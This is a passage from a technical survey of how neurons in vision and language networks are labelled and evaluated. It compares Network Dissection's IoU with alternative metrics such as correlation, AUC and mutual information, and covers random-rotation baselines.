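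For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an average of 45% of the pictures generated from Network Dissection's labels strongly activated the neuron, compared with 58% for the best earlier method and 86% for the paper's own method. The paper's method uses this same test to reject labels, which partly explains its lead. The Network Dissection result is more informative because more than half of the pictures failed to activate the neuron strongly, although some of those pictures may have been poor.

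*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) proposes a cheaper check that needs no new images. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) define it as

detection accuracy = images where the unit is active on the concept / images that contain the concept

Detection accuracy measures how consistently a unit responds to what its label describes, no matter how much of the area the unit's activation covers. Adding a concept to the label with OR adds all of that concept's images to the denominator, so a concept the unit seldom responds to lowers the score. IoU is less sensitive to this. In ResNet-18, formulas of up to three concepts had a higher IoU than the single-concept label for 99.8% of units, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43%. As formulas grew to ten concepts, IoU generally rose and detection accuracy generally fell.

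Makinwa and colleagues then used the measure as a stopping rule, ending the search when a longer formula no longer improved detection accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units kept a single concept. They judged by inspection that the single concept summed up the longer formula well for 179 of these units. For the other 66, the single concept was kept only because longer formulas did not improve the measure.

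This is a sensible brake on long formulas, but it does not replace a held-out test, because it uses the same images as the search. It also ignores false alarms. A unit that was active somewhere on every object in every picture would have perfect detection accuracy for all objects. (Some later papers use the same name for the share of the concept's pixels that the unit covers, which gives different numbers.)

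### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Beam search can miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that look poor at first but would have improved later. La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to know how often this happens. Their algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each unfinished formula could still reach. If one formula's highest possible IoU is below the IoU that another is certain to reach, the algorithm drops the first formula and everything that could be built from it. The formula that remains at the end is guaranteed to be the best one of up to three concepts. With Broden's masks, this takes about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours.

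| Network | Units where beam search missed the optimal formula | Mean IoU for those units, beam search | Mean IoU for those units, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains from optimal search are tiny, so poor searching doesn't explain the low scores. But the two searches can return formulas with the same score and different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except those in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels but does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms. IoU cannot distinguish the two formulas because they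 differ only on images that the dataset lacks.

A better search still depends on the labels available to it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces hand-drawn masks with masks from a segmentation model that can outline whatever the user names. On a scene classifier, the average IoU for the strongest range of activations was 0.079 with these masks and 0.070 with human ones. This small difference does not show that the new masks are more accurate. The segmentation model is also a neural network and may make some of the same mistakes as the network under study. In the same activation range, the two kinds of masks led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some disagreements were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same kind of object.

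The advantage is clearer where no suitable human masks exist. For a network that recognises bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin generated masks for species, colours and body parts, and the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.077. When they probed the same network with human masks from a collection of indoor and street scenes, the average was 0.052, but the label "pool table" had an IoU of 0.328. That is higher than the best example in the original Network Dissection paper, even though pool tables are absent from the bird photographs and irrelevant to the network's task. Apparently a unit can align closely with an object it was never trained on, perhaps because of a shared colour or texture.

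One hundred people also rated the labels from 1 to 5. For the bird network, labels from generated masks scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, against 1.51 for labels from indoor and street scenes. The gap was much smaller when people rated whether the concepts appeared in the active regions, at 3.32 against 3.17. A third method with a fixed vocabulary scored highest on that question, at 3.83, but its labels were often general words such as "bird", which are hard to mark as wrong when every picture shows a bird.

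Users can add missing labels after looking at the images. One unit seemed to respond to shops, but the dataset had no shop label, and the search had returned "trade name" and "brand name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added shop labels, the new concepts appeared in the formula and its IoU rose. Adding labels is a good way to fix an obvious gap, but it also lets a person keep suggesting labels until one fits, so the result needs testing on new images as much as a long formula does.

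### Letting a language model suggest the label

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates that process of suggesting and checking. It starts with ten class names from ImageNet, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A language model receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader summary, and the method keeps the highest-scoring label. For one neuron, the early suggestions included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the chosen labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

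The LINE paper evaluated its labels on CoSy, a benchmark that also uses generated images. CoSy measures how well a neuron's activation separates pictures of the labelled concept from unrelated pictures. One of its measures is the AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random unrelated one, where chance is 0.5. Over six networks, LINE averaged 0.95, and three earlier methods averaged 0.84, 0.82 and 0.76.

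LINE has an unfair advantage on this benchmark because it chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, and the benchmark tests them in nearly the same way with the same generator. To address this, Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, and its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also ran a test without generated images, correlating each neuron's activations on real photographs with a separate model's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph. LINE again did best on average, but its correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for the others. A label can thus identify pictures that strongly activate a neuron and still explain very little of its activity across a whole dataset.

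Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels more directly by using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene alone. When they removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activation of the matching neurons fell almost to zero. This is better evidence than overlap, since it rules out the possibility that the neuron was responding to the sky behind the volcano or the tracks under the train. But these examples were selected. The editing model also sometimes fails to remove the object or adds visible errors, so if the activation stays high, the label may be wrong or the edit may have failed.

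### What do weaker activations show?

All of the IoU scores for Network Dissection and for Mu and Andreas's image formulas ignore 99.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that this gives only a partial picture. They divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. These are the results for ResNet-18, with range 1 the weakest:

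| Range | Mean IoU | Units with an "unspecialized" label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% |

An unspecialized label is something like "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same sort of label in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, so they think the search returns such labels when there is no pattern to find. The range with by far the highest IoU therefore has the least meaningful labels.

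The formula for chance scores explains how this can happen. If a range contains a third of all positions and a label covers half of all pixels, their IoU will be 0.25 even if they are unrelated. Comparing IoU between ranges of different widths therefore doesn't show which range is easier to interpret.

The middle ranges are more promising. One unit responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as the activation increased. In general, weaker activations matched broad concepts such as "building" or "sky", and stronger ones matched particular objects. The weaker activations also tended to surround the stronger ones in the image. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization. Part of the pattern may come from enlarging the activation maps, since interpolation puts a rim of medium values around every peak. Whatever surrounds an object would then appear in the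 medium range, even if the unit responded only to the object.

Other units had unrelated labels in different ranges, such as neuron 368, which aligned with windmills, closets and amusement parks. When La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as having one meaning only if its labels were related across all five ranges, about 85% failed, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found when looking only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that judging whether labels are related is subjective. The test is also strict, because most units have an unspecialized label in range 1, and a label like "black OR blue OR grey" is related to few others.

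Some evidence supports concentrating on the highest activations instead. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. They measured how strongly each token activated the direction associated with a labelled concept, such as "person", rather than measuring single convolutional units. Most tokens that belonged to a concept had activations indistinguishable from those of background tokens. Even in the best layers, on average only about 40% of the concept's tokens exceeded the level that 2% of unrelated tokens also reach.

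The strongest activations were much more reliable. Detecting a concept worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens could pass. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this gave an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model whether the concept was present gave 0.69. For directions from sparse autoencoders, however, including more of the weaker activations made little difference.

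These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies address different questions. Goldberg and colleagues ask which activations are good evidence that a given concept is present, and find that the highest ones are. La Rosa and colleagues ask what a unit responds to at each activation level, which matters for predicting its ordinary behaviour. Medium activations can be poor evidence for any one concept and still affect later layers. There is little disagreement about the weakest activations, since La Rosa and colleagues found mostly empty labels there and Ji and colleagues warn that low activations lead to ambiguous descriptions.

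The result for transformers also implies that a direction can be very good at detecting whether a concept is in an image but have a low IoU, which measures how well it outlines the concept. If only 10% of the concept's tokens pass the threshold, the IoU cannot exceed 0.10.

### Units that respond when something is missing

All the methods so far look for things that are present when a unit is active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode the absence of a concept. It defines a neuron as encoding a concept's absence in an image if adding the concept to that image would lower the neuron's activation. Such a neuron must have a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept. It must also have some other source of activation, or it would never be active.

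For example, suppose a neuron computes

a = max(0, 2 × setter − 3 × spaniel)

where "setter" and "spaniel" are the activations of two earlier units. With setter at 1 and spaniel at 0, the neuron's activation is 2. If spaniel rises to 1, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Now compare a second neuron that computes max(0, 2 × setter) and has no connection to the spaniel unit. In photographs that show only one breed at a time, both neurons are active on setters and silent on spaniels. Their active areas are the same, so they have the same IoU for every concept, although spaniel features suppress only the first one.

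Formulas with NOT do not solve this. "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" means that the unit is seldom active on blue water. Blue may suppress the unit, or the unit may need green or brown and be unaffected by blue. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by taking the 100 images that activated each channel most and pasting a 48-by-48-pixel patch, about 5% of a standard 224-by-224 image, into a random corner of each. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activate the channel least.

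They ran the same test with patches showing the concepts that Mu and Andreas's search had put after NOT. For the channels that had such a concept, the average was 2.51, practically the same as 2.53 with random patches. So NOT in these formulas usually marks a place where the unit happens to be inactive, not something that suppresses it.

Hesse and colleagues found examples of suppression between similar classes. One ResNet-50 channel that is important for recognising border collies is active on border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. "Border collie" could be a good label for that channel by IoU, but someone who knew only the label would not expect the channel's response to drop when a Leonberger appears in the image.

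## Is intersection-over-union a better measure than the alternatives?

IoU is one of many ways to compare a unit's activity with a concept, and researchers often don't explain why they chose a particular metric. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics and found that IoU avoids two faults that most of the others have. Pearson correlation also avoids both faults and is better at identifying the correct label. How well IoU works also depends on the activity threshold, which Network Dissection sets in advance.

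### One framework for many metrics

NeuronEval, a framework by Oikarinen and colleagues, describes every evaluation as a metric that computes a score from two lists of numbers. One list contains the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset, and the other contains a label or probability for the concept's presence in each input. An input can be an image, a pixel or a token, and the labels can come from people or from a model. Nineteen earlier studies, including Network Dissection, fit this description.

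Both lists concern only which inputs activate the unit, so no metric computed from them can show whether the network relies on it.

The simplest metrics need yes-or-no values in both lists, so every input falls into one of four groups. Let B be the number of inputs with both activity and the concept, A the number with activity only, C the number with the concept only, and N the number with neither.

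| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | B / (B + A) | share of active inputs that show the concept |
| Precision | B / (B + C) | share of concept inputs that activate the unit |
| IoU | B / (B + A + C) | overlap divided by combined area |
| F1 | 2B / (2B + A + C) | harmonic mean of recall and precision |
| Accuracy | (B + N) / (B + A + C + N) | share of inputs where label and activity agree |

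Papers differ in which measure they call "recall" and which they call "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so recall is the share of *active* inputs that show the concept. If the unit is treated as a detector of the concept, the same share is called precision. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), from the same group, use the names in this second way in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. This section uses the definitions in the table. By those definitions, Gale and colleagues measured recall when they counted buses among a unit's top 100 photographs, and the detection accuracy of Makinwa and colleagues is close to precision.

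F1 looks like a separate measure but carries the same information as IoU. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by B + A + C gives

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank the labels for a unit in the same order. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, and the best example in the original Network Dissection paper, with an IoU of 0.293, has an F1 of 0.45. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several units. Two units with IoUs of 0.10 and 0.50 have a higher mean IoU than two units at 0.29, but a lower mean F1 (0.42 against 0.45).

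Other metrics use the full range of values in at least one list:

- **AUC** is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The AUC in the CoSy benchmark works the other way round, comparing activations on inputs with and without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call that version inverse AUC.
- **AUPRC** is the area under the precision-recall curve. It comes from lowering a cut-off on the concept values step by step, computing precision at each step, and weighting it by the recall gained in that step.
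- **Pearson correlation** is the average of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) over all inputs, divided by the standard deviations of both lists. It runs from −1 to 1 and needs no threshold.
- **Mean activation difference** is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues start with a made-up neuron that responds only to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

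| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Suppose a neuron activates on every picture of a pet and on no others. Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision also gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", because every picture of a dog or cat activates the neuron. IoU and F1 give a perfect score only to "pet".

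Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that don't require knowing what the words mean. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of a correct concept's labels to imitate a concept that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric should fall in both tests. It passes a test if it drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and on real units in eight set-ups with image and language models.

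Five of the 18 metrics passed every test: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, AUPRC and cosine similarity, which is like correlation without subtracting the means. Most of the failures involve rare concepts. The scores below are calculated from the metrics' definitions for a neuron whose activation is 1 on exactly the 1,000 pictures in a million that show one breed of dog, and 0 on the rest.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
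|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |

With twice as many labels, half of the pictures labelled as the breed do not activate the neuron. Accuracy hardly changes, because the 1,000 wrong labels are few compared with the 998,000 pictures that have neither activity nor a label. AUC also hardly changes, because it compares active pictures with inactive ones, and only about one inactive picture in a thousand has a wrong label. IoU ignores the pictures with neither activity nor a label, so it drops to 0.50 however large the collection is.

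The problem mostly goes away for common concepts. AUC passed both tests on a set of bird attributes that each appear in at least 5% of the pictures. But sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be active rarely, so AUC is a risky choice for them.

A concept's rarity alone is not enough reason to reject AUC (also called AUROC). In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the popular claim that AUPRC is generally better when positive cases are rare. They prove that AUC gives all false positives equal weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores, and argue that the choice should depend on the use. That seems right, but it still counts against AUC for judging labels. Someone who reads "dog" and expects the unit to respond to dogs cares how many dog pictures fail to activate it, and the number of other pictures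 that fail to activate it is irrelevant.

Rare concepts also make some scores hard to estimate. Yan and colleagues give an error bound for each metric. The bound for IoU depends on how many inputs activate the unit or are labelled with the concept, while the bound for inverse AUC depends on the total number of inputs multiplied by the share with the concept and the share without it. In one of their simulations, 5% of inputs activate the unit and 0.1% show the concept. With 10,000 images, their formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that IoU is within about 0.06 of its true value, but inverse AUC only within 0.43. These are worst-case bounds, and even the IoU margin is of little use here because the true IoU is only 0.018.

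Metrics that fail one test can still be useful in combination. When researchers generate pictures of a concept and compare them with ordinary photographs, some of the photographs may contain the concept without being labelled for it. Mean activation difference and inverse AUC work well despite these missing labels, for the same reason that they fail the Missing Labels Test, but they give high scores to labels that are too specific. This may partly explain why the labels of Zaigrajew and colleagues did so much better on CoSy than on real photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with human ratings of the most activating inputs, then combining the two into an F1 score.

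### What the threshold does to IoU

Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. Their ideal neuron is active exactly as often as its concept appears. Network Dissection instead counts every unit as active at 0.5% of positions, whatever the concept.

How much labeling errors lower IoU depends on the concept's size relative to the unit's active area. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, including the whole active area, the IoU is 0.10. Deleting a random half of the concept's labels lowers it to 0.091, while doubling the labeled area lowers it to 0.05. If the concept instead covers 0.05% of the pixels, all within the active area, the IoU is again 0.10, but deleting half of the labels lowers it to 0.05, and doubling the labeled area by adding pixels outside the active area lowers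 it to 0.091.

With a fixed threshold, IoU behaves much like precision for common concepts and much like recall for rare ones. Halving a common concept's mask or doubling a rare concept's mask can have little effect on the score. IoU would still pass both tests, because both changes in the score are larger than 0.001, but passing is less reassuring than it sounds.

A tight threshold might also explain an odd result among the real neurons. In the output layer of a scene classifier, IoU dropped by the required amount for only 57% of neurons in the Missing Labels Test. The average share across all eight set-ups was 94%, so IoU passed overall. For correlation, the share never fell below 97% in either test.

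The tests also used labels for whole images or single tokens rather than pixel masks, so they didn't measure one possible strength of Network Dissection, which is that it checks *where* in the image a unit is active. Yan and colleagues resampled the probing images 100 times and found that Network Dissection's labels for ResNet-50 neurons changed less than those from CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons using a model trained on images and captions. They suggest that using location makes the labels more stable, but the two methods also use different vocabularies and metrics, so the comparison doesn't show whether location is the reason.

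### Can the metrics find a known answer?

Some neurons have a correct label. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, and each neuron in the last layer of a language model stands for one possible next token. Oikarinen and colleagues used every metric to score every pairing of such a neuron with a candidate label, then checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They summarised the results with AUPRC, where 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every wrong one.

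The table gives the average over ten set-ups and the results for two of them. The first uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, and the second adds 400 broader classes with matching neurons.

| Metric | Average | ImageNet classes | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
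| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the candidates are separate classes, almost any metric finds the right one. The choice of metric matters when the candidates include broad and narrow labels for the same thing. Recall then does terribly, because any broader class that includes the correct one scores equally well. Real vocabularies can have this overlap, since a language model can propose a label at any level of detail.

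Correlation also had the best average rank over the ten set-ups, at 1.6 compared with 6.7 for IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues think that metrics that treat activity as yes or no do worse because they discard the strength of each activation and no single threshold suits every neuron. IoU ranked poorly even though the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on a separate 5% of the neurons, a step that Network Dissection doesn't include.

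IoU scores only slightly higher than precision, even though precision fails the Missing Labels Test. On neurons trained to recognise bird attributes, inverse AUC, which fails the same test, scored 0.90, while IoU scored only 0.64. So the tests can reveal a possible fault in a metric, but they do not predict which metric will do best on a given set of neurons.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation, a fault that neither test detects. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird neurons, cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric changed. The next layer could cancel such a constant by adjusting its own constants, so the shift is irrelevant to what a neuron responds to. Correlation is the safer choice because it subtracts the mean first.

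Nearly all of this evidence comes from units trained to match a labelled concept. A hidden unit may respond to several things, or to something without a name, and then no single concept is the correct label for it. The ranking of metrics may well carry over to hidden units, but these results cannot confirm that.

### Scoring on a biased sample

Correlation needs a concept value for every input, which is expensive when people or large language models supply the values. In 2023 OpenAI published descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model, along with a cheaper way to score them. GPT-4 read each description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a few text passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Some passages were the ones that activated the neuron most, and the others were random.

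Oikarinen and colleagues used samples of 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones. Such samples make broad descriptions look better than they are. For example, the label for the dog-breed neuron covers 1,000 correct pictures and 1,000 wrong ones. The top 25 pictures all show the breed, and each random picture has a one in a thousand chance of being wrongly labelled. About 97.5% of samples therefore contain no wrongly labelled pictures, and the label looks perfect on them, although half of the pictures it covers don't activate the neuron. Correlation on such samples failed the Extra Labels Test, and its average score for neurons of known function fell from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below that of recall.

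In language, the mixture also makes it easy to get a respectable score without identifying the right words. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. Giving every token the true average activation of its passage raised the correlation to 0.288, even though this cannot distinguish one word from another. Predicting 1 for the first five passages in each file and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, because the files list the most activating passages first.

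GPT-4's input did not include the order of the files, so the result did not come from cheating. A description that correctly identifies the subject of the top passages also deserves some credit. But a score of 0.160 could come entirely from telling those passages apart from random ones. Chen recommends separately reporting how well the predictions work within passages.

In a related test called fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores this test with AUC. In stored runs from Neuronpedia, Chen found that passages where the feature was inactive usually had a different number of marks from those where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in inactive passages, averaged 96.9% accuracy over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 83.8%.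 They may not have used this clue, since removing it left one model's accuracy almost unchanged. Chen concludes that the level of such scores is little guide to a description, but does not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

Researchers can choose informative inputs without this bias. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, show raters mostly images that seem likely to contain the concept and activate the neuron. They then correct for choosing these images more often, so an image that was 50 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling gets one fiftieth of the weight. This method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

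The raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, that error rate would produce roughly 150 false positives for every true positive. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with an image model's estimate of whether the concept was present. Together, the two changes cut the cost of evaluating one label for one neuron from about $108 to $0.72.

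The method was used on 200 neurons from two ImageNet classifiers, with labels from five methods. Average correlations between label and activity ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activity that a linear prediction from the label explains, so even the highest average corresponds to about 6%. Noisy ratings probably lower these numbers somewhat.

Network Dissection was not among the five, because it had done poorly in a preliminary round that used a model instead of raters. Its labels for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.12, and formulas of up to three concepts, in the style of Mu and Andreas, reached 0.14. The best single-concept method reached 0.24, but it chooses labels to fit the whole range of activations, which suits a test based on correlation. Broden also lacks most of the animal species that ImageNet neurons respond to, so the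 result partly reflects Broden's vocabulary, not only IoU.

### How exclusive is a unit?

Each of these metrics scores a unit against one label at a time. If a unit matches "car" well and "road" and "wheel" nearly as well, the score for "car" does not show it. Two studies from 2026 measure this directly using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information needs no activity threshold and can detect nonlinear relationships. It also ignores direction, so a neuron that becomes less active when a concept appears can score as highly as one that becomes more active.

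Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, compute the mutual information between each neuron and each concept, then rank the neurons for every concept. If p is the share of neurons that do at least as well as the one in question, then

surprisal = −log p

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

They use surprisal to measure saliency, which is how much a neuron stands out for a concept. They applied both measures to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, on four tasks with hospital emergency records, using diagnostic codes as the concepts. With 2,304 neurons, the top neuron for any concept has a surprisal of log 2,304, or 7.74, however weak its connection to the concept. Surprisal is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a match.

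Most neurons did not stand out for any diagnosis. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and concept with the best balance of the two measures, and the result was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. The most selective of these pairs linked a neuron to congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73. They conclude that they found no "grandmother cell", neuroscientists' term for a neuron that responds to only one concept.

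A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), drops the ranking and defines saliency as the mutual information itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is then one concept's share of the neuron's total saliency. To see what scores chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses among the patient records and recomputed them. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective.

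One problem with selectivity is that it depends on the length of the concept list. A neuron equally related to every concept has a selectivity of 0.042 with the study's 24 broad diagnoses and 0.003 with its 354 detailed ones. Knauer and colleagues point out that this is why the significant results fell into separate clusters, with higher values for the broad diagnoses. The best matches also changed between the studies. All four pairs selected in the first study involved transport accidents or congenital malformations. Neither was among the best matches in the second study, which included heart disease, depression and cancer. The second study also used a newer version of TabPFN and excluded rare diagnoses, so the new definition may not be the only cause of the change.

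## Would random directions or untrained networks score as well?

Knauer and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses to find what a neuron would score if it had no connection to any diagnosis. A unit that scores higher than this might still match concepts no better than a random mixture of the layer's units or a unit in a network with random weights.

### Single units and random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. They found the images that most activated a unit, did the same for a random direction in the layer, and compared the two sets by eye. The images in each set seemed to have something in common. If that is right, labelling a unit "car" is arbitrary, because almost any direction could be labelled just as well.

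Bau and colleagues tested the claim with IoU by replacing the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixing weights form a random rotation matrix Q, whose rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. If f(x) lists the units' activations at one position, the mixtures' activations there are r = Qf(x).

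With only two units, one for cars and one for dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = 0.71 × car + 0.71 × dog

r₂ = 0.71 × dog − 0.71 × car

A car picture's activations change from (1, 0) to (r₁, r₂) = (0.71, −0.71), and a dog picture's change from (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71). The first new unit responds equally to cars and dogs, so neither label fits it well. The car activation can still be recovered as 0.71 × r₁ − 0.71 × r₂.

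The same works for 256 units. Multiplying r by Qᵀ, which is Q with its rows and columns swapped, undoes the rotation. If the rest of the original network computes g(f(x)), a network that computes g(Qᵀr) has the same output. If the next step multiplies by weights W, the network can use WQᵀ instead, with no extra step. To test whether a network can also learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotation from scratch and got 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

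The rotation changed the concept scores far more than the accuracy, leaving the layer with 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the count fell gradually as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The count dropped in both, but more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

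Two networks can therefore compute the same outputs and have very different numbers of detectors, so the count does not measure how well a network does its task. The result also contradicts Szegedy and colleagues, at least for IoU in this layer. This may be because they looked only at the images that activated each direction most. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

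Still, the random mixtures produced a fifth as many unique detectors as the units did, so some labels in a list of detectors are no better than those an arbitrary direction could get.

Training conditions can also weaken the advantage of single units. An AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, had far fewer detectors than the standard version, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they did not test this.

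### Are there better directions than single units?

A random mixture of units is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, its typical weight on each unit is only 1/16, so it blends nearly all of them. It is as unlikely to be close to any other particular direction as it is to be close to a single unit. If the network represented "car" as a mixture of five units, a random rotation would almost never produce a direction close to that mixture. The rotation test shows that units score higher than typical directions, but a deliberate search could still find directions that score higher than the units.

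Fong and Vedaldi searched for such directions using the concept masks. For each of 682 concepts, they trained one weight per unit, and marked a pixel as showing the concept if

Σ wₖ × (1 if unit k is active there, otherwise 0) > 0

They then compared the mixture with the best single unit on images that they had used for neither the training nor the choice of unit. In a second test, they used average activations to predict whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the single unit in AlexNet:

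| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Many of the exceptions probably occurred because training failed, not because the concept belongs to one unit. For detection at conv5, the mixture lost on 133 concepts, 103 of which appeared in at most 20 training images. For outlining, the mixture also did badly on objects that cover less than 1% of an image.

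At conv5, outlines stopped improving at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These numbers differ partly because some concepts cover more pixels than others. As in Network Dissection, each unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, and a mixture can mark a pixel only where at least one of its units is active. The average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, so covering it takes at least 18 units, however well each one matches. A single unit could in principle cover an object that takes up less than 0.5% of the dataset, so if adding units improves the outline of such an object, that is better evidence that the network spreads the concept over several units, as superposition predicts.

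At conv5, units with higher IoU for a concept still tended to get larger weights in the mixture for that concept, and the correlation was significant for 82% of concepts. But many units contribute to more than one concept. For example, unit 66 responds to the torsos of farm animals and helps outline sheep, horses and cows.

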